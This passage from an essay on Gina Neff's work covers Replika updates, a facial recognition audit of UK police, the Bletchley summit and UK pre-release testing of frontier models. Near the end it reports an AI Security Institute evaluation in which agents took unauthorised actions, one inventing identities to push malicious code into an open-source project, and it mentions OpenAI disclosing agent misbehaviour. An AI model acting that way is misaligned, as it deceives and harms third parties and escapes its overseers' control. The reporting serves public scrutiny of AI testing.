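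People who post on Reddit about an update are likely to be more upset than those who don't mind it or quietly delete the app, so the posts cannot show how common these reactions were. *Me and My Bot* cites a larger study by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, which examined more than 3,300 posts from 24 Reddit communities and found that people with romantic AI companions wrote less about romance than about the technical and institutional conditions that made it possible. That supports Neff and Nagy's focus on updates, but the evidence still comes from Reddit.

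Surveys can reach people who do not post online. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. It also reports that Replika's change provoked more sadness on Reddit than OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

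ChatGPT and Replika may differ less than their marketing suggests. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users, found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. Neff and Nagy's account could therefore apply well beyond companion apps. But these studies concentrate on active or heavy users, so they provide little evidence about people who use chatbots casually or have stopped using them.

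## Audits and public positions on AI, 2021 to 2026

In October 2022 the Minderoo Centre published an audit of how British police forces were using facial recognition software, which can compare the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs the police hold. Unlike Replika's users, who chose to install the app even though they had little control over what its owner did to it, these people have usually not chosen to be scanned.

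Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, developed the audit in a year-long project funded by a Rotary Foundation scholarship. Neff ran the centre, introduced the audit at its launch and wrote a conference paper about it with Radiya-Dixit in 2023. The audit is mainly Radiya-Dixit's work, though it follows the sociotechnical approach that Neff had long argued for.

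### The facial recognition audit

Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, compiled minimum ethical and legal standards for police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. They drew on existing research and feedback from academics, government, campaign groups and police organisations. The standards apply to live facial recognition (cameras scanning passers-by), searches of older images, and officers' use of phones to identify someone. The criteria include whether police comply with human rights law and consult affected communities.

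A camera that never misidentified anyone could still fail such an audit if, for example, the police had no clear legal basis for scanning a crowd or had never asked local people what they thought of it.

Radiya-Dixit scored three deployments, which Biometric Update lists with their dates:

- South Wales Police's trial from 2017 to 2019, which the Court of Appeal later ruled unlawful
- the Metropolitan Police's trial of live facial recognition from 2016 to 2019
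- South Wales Police's trial of facial recognition on mobile phones in 2021 and 2022

All three failed. JURIST's *Cambridge report finds UK police use of facial recognition technology may breach* (2022) summarised the main problems as privacy, discrimination and accountability. According to ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*, the researchers found that police had not consulted the public, particularly marginalised communities, or published enough data for outsiders to check their work. Radiya-Dixit also said that people harmed by the technology had no robust way to seek redress.

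All three trials failed the audit, which is less surprising than it sounds because a court had already ruled against one of them, two had ended three years before the audit came out, and the researchers set the pass mark themselves. The audit's more lasting use is probably as a scorecard, which the centre published separately so that regulators, campaigners and other researchers could apply it to later deployments. Even with the scorecard, an outsider often cannot tell whether a police force skipped a safeguard or just never published the evidence for it.

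The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy launched the report with a press release, *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022). Calling for a ban went further than the audit required, and it fits awkwardly with minimum standards, since a force that met them could presumably keep using the technology. Neff's own statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, was milder, saying the goal was to assess whether police had used "known practices for the safe and ethical use of these technologies".

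In April 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published better evidence on accuracy from tests of the systems used by the same two forces. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the independent testing and accepted that the results showed a "substantial improvement". But its response, *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), argued that accuracy did not settle the question of oversight.

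South Wales Police did better in a later official audit. In August 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, completed its first audit of police facial recognition, at South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police. The ICO was "encouraged" by its findings, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. This suggests practice had improved since the trials, but the two audits are hard to compare because the ICO checked compliance with data protection law, within a scope agreed with the forces, while Radiya-Dixit's standards also covered matters such as public consultation. Writing as deputy commissioner in *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*, Keaney (2025) explained the regulator's position and still warned of discrimination and misidentification.

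The Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and then used it only every few months. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police facial recognition explained*, the force now regularly sends the cameras to events and busy parts of London. Judges were still helping to define the limits on its use in 2026. In May, Responsible AI UK published a post by Marion Oswald and three colleagues about the High Court's Thompson case, setting out five questions that, on their reading, the court wants asked about live facial recognition.

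### Monitoring AI at work

Like the police audit, a later project of Neff's at Queen Mary looks at technology already in use. Queen Mary University of London advertised for a researcher to join her group and help develop AI safety guidelines, including ways to monitor and reduce "sociotechnical AI risks" in workplaces after a system is deployed. The advertisement listed UKRI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute as funders, and offered the post initially until February 2026. The institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced AI models and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The use of its old name suggests that the project began around the end of 2024 or early 2025. In December 2024 Queen Mary University of London (2024) was also advertising for a senior scientist to oversee Neff's "newly established lab".

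Suppose a call centre buys software to summarise customers' calls. Tests before the purchase can measure how accurate the summaries are, but they can't show that six months later managers have started ranking staff by what the summaries contain, or that staff have stopped correcting mistakes because they have no time. Someone has to keep checking. Workers are likely to notice these problems first, but they need to feel safe enough to complain.

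Neff's research on building sites supports this approach, since much of the trouble there came from contracts and budgets, which no software test would have covered. But an advertisement describes plans rather than results, so it is not evidence that the guidelines work.

### The Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of "frontier AI", the term it used for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Neff spent much of those two days at the AI Fringe, a programme of talks alongside the summit, and gave several broadcast interviews. She described the week in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), a series of posts for the Minderoo Centre.

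Neff supported the summit. On its eve, she wrote that it would help researchers and governments do "important horizon scanning" of safety concerns, and that they needed to engage all the leading AI powers. She was also pleased that the social scientists Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson would attend, because they would represent sociotechnical approaches.

After hearing the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, speak at the Royal Society on 26 October, Neff wrote that AI safety "isn't just a technical problem". She wanted better training in AI skills, new legislation, and more capacity for Britain's existing regulators, which each handle AI in their own sector. She wrote that the summit would discuss none of these, though they were "the policies that people care about". The Minderoo Centre had its own proposals, including tax breaks for companies that invested in AI skills.

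On the summit's first day she made the same argument to Andrew Marr on LBC radio. By Neff's account, she told him that the concerns most people care about were "not on the table", and talked about jobs, families and digital skills. Marr replied that she had given him a "prickle of optimism" about the future of AI regulation.

Neff used the word "safety" more broadly than the summit's organisers did. That morning she had discussed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on BBC Radio 4. She recorded that a week earlier she had attended a Royal Society meeting on AI's risks to science and then an event about the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition. Her definition has the advantage of including people whom AI is already harming, but it also makes the subject too large for a two-day meeting to cover in full.

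### Whether the agenda was too narrow

A defender of the summit could reply that its narrow scope helped it achieve more. Governments that would never agree on employment law might still agree that nobody should be able to use a chatbot to build a biological weapon. Other forums could take up jobs and skills, as the AI Fringe was already doing that week.

The record of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence for this reply. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the think tank CEPA reports that it has evaluated more than 30. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Anthropic also credited AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with having "materially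 improved the security of our systems". Companies have reasons to be polite about government testers, but the repairs to GPT-5 are a concrete result. However, the British government might have set up the institute without a summit.

Neff worked on a 2024 brief about priorities for the Paris AI Action Summit, which was held in February 2025 and had a broader agenda than earlier summits. Its declaration mentioned inclusive AI and reducing digital divides, and both Britain and the United States refused to sign. Their refusal could be read as a warning about broad agendas, although the British government's stated objections concerned "global governance" and national security, not jobs and skills (Fortune, 2025).

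The reply is weak because it assumes that other forums would handle everything else. The AI Fringe brought together many of the right people, but it could not pass laws or inspect products. Neff wrote in her entry for the summit's second day that without meaningful regulation, the risks of frontier models were a burden on "us". AISI's support for her workplace project was one modest exception to the narrow focus. In February 2025, though, the government revised the institute's mission and gave it its present name, replacing "safety" with "security".

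Neff discussed harms from chatbots on the BBC in November 2025. A narrow approach can miss such harms. For example, Replika's users were distressed because the company had changed a product they were attached to. Even a well-run AISI test of whether a model would help with biological weapons would not have predicted that distress.

Events in 2026 made the summit's concerns look better founded. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, by the 16th of that month. In 2023 the possibility that agents would act against their developers' wishes had seemed remote to many people, and the summit's organisers were right to look ahead to it. The cases also support Neff's claim that safety is more than a technical problem, because the public depended on OpenAI to notice the misbehaviour and disclose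 it. They are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, since nobody outside the company knows how many cases went unnoticed or unpublished.

### Testing products under relaxed rules

By 2026 the British government had proposed an "AI Growth Lab", a regulatory sandbox in which companies could try out AI products while the government temporarily relaxed some rules. Sandboxes usually cover a single industry, such as finance, but this one would cover the whole economy.

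On 7 January, Responsible AI UK (2026) replied to the government's call for evidence. The programme asked the researchers leading its projects for their views and combined their answers into one document, which lists Neff as one of nine named contributors. She was therefore willing to put her name to the reply, but it doesn't show which parts she wrote.

The researchers welcomed sandboxes in principle, but some expected this one to have no effect on AI development, while others thought it would make development somewhat easier. They saw a benefit in having several regulators examine a product together, because companies could not then seek out the most lenient one. But this could also cause delays while the regulators argued about the terms.

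They were firmer that the government should never suspend certain laws, including the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act, copyright law, and the main principles of data protection. They wanted safety standards to stay in force wherever harm might be irreversible, as with robots. But they were open to relaxing rules that require a human to do a task, if an AI system could do it at least as well and the trial was supervised. Companies would remain liable for any damage.

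In the response, the researchers also argue that some apparent barriers are misunderstandings. For instance, organisations often refuse to share properly anonymised data because they wrongly think data protection law still covers it. A telephone hotline could correct that without suspending any rule. The researchers worry, too, about "risk washing", where a company uses its place in a sandbox to make a product look safer than it is.

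Their strongest criticism was that the proposal gave no role to the people companies would test these products on. They recommended panels of the public, audits in which users take part, and a statutory oversight committee with independent experts. They also opposed using a successful trial as a reason to bypass Parliament's usual procedures. These recommendations were close to what Neff had wanted in 2023, but more detailed. So much oversight would also be expensive, and a small company might decide that the sandbox was more trouble than the ordinary rules. The programme also had an interest of its own, since it asked the government to make university start-ups eligible and said that its own start-ups could benefit.

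### Anthropic and the UK's testers

Pre-release testing was the main practical achievement of the narrow approach, but on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1, only to approved partners, without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

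On 11 September, Responsible AI UK published an article under a headline announcing "the end of the road for mutual collaboration" on assessing frontier AI. Aled Lloyd Owen was the lead author, and Neff, Gopal Ramchurn and Wendy Hall contributed. The Growth Lab response was also joint work in which Neff was not the main author.

Anthropic gave no public reason for withholding the model. One possible reason is an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's earlier model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the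 person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI said the test did not reflect commercial use because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged that its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations. But the pause is at best a partial explanation, because the company still gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers.

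Pressure from Washington is another possibility. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises press reports that, later in September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy may already have applied to Mythos 5.1. At about the same time, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but American officials may have finished testing it first.

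The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. But Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". He noted that AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI, so leaving it out could weaken testing as well as snub Britain.

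The headline on the Responsible AI UK article soon looked too gloomy, because on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that he was "very confident" of testing the latest models. But he had to work with the American government to get that result, which is different from a voluntary arrangement between a company and a testing body. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

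Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory, since an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". His argument is a more specific version of Neff's 2023 complaint about the lack of meaningful regulation. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but it could not force an American company to sell there. In any case, Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a small group of partners.
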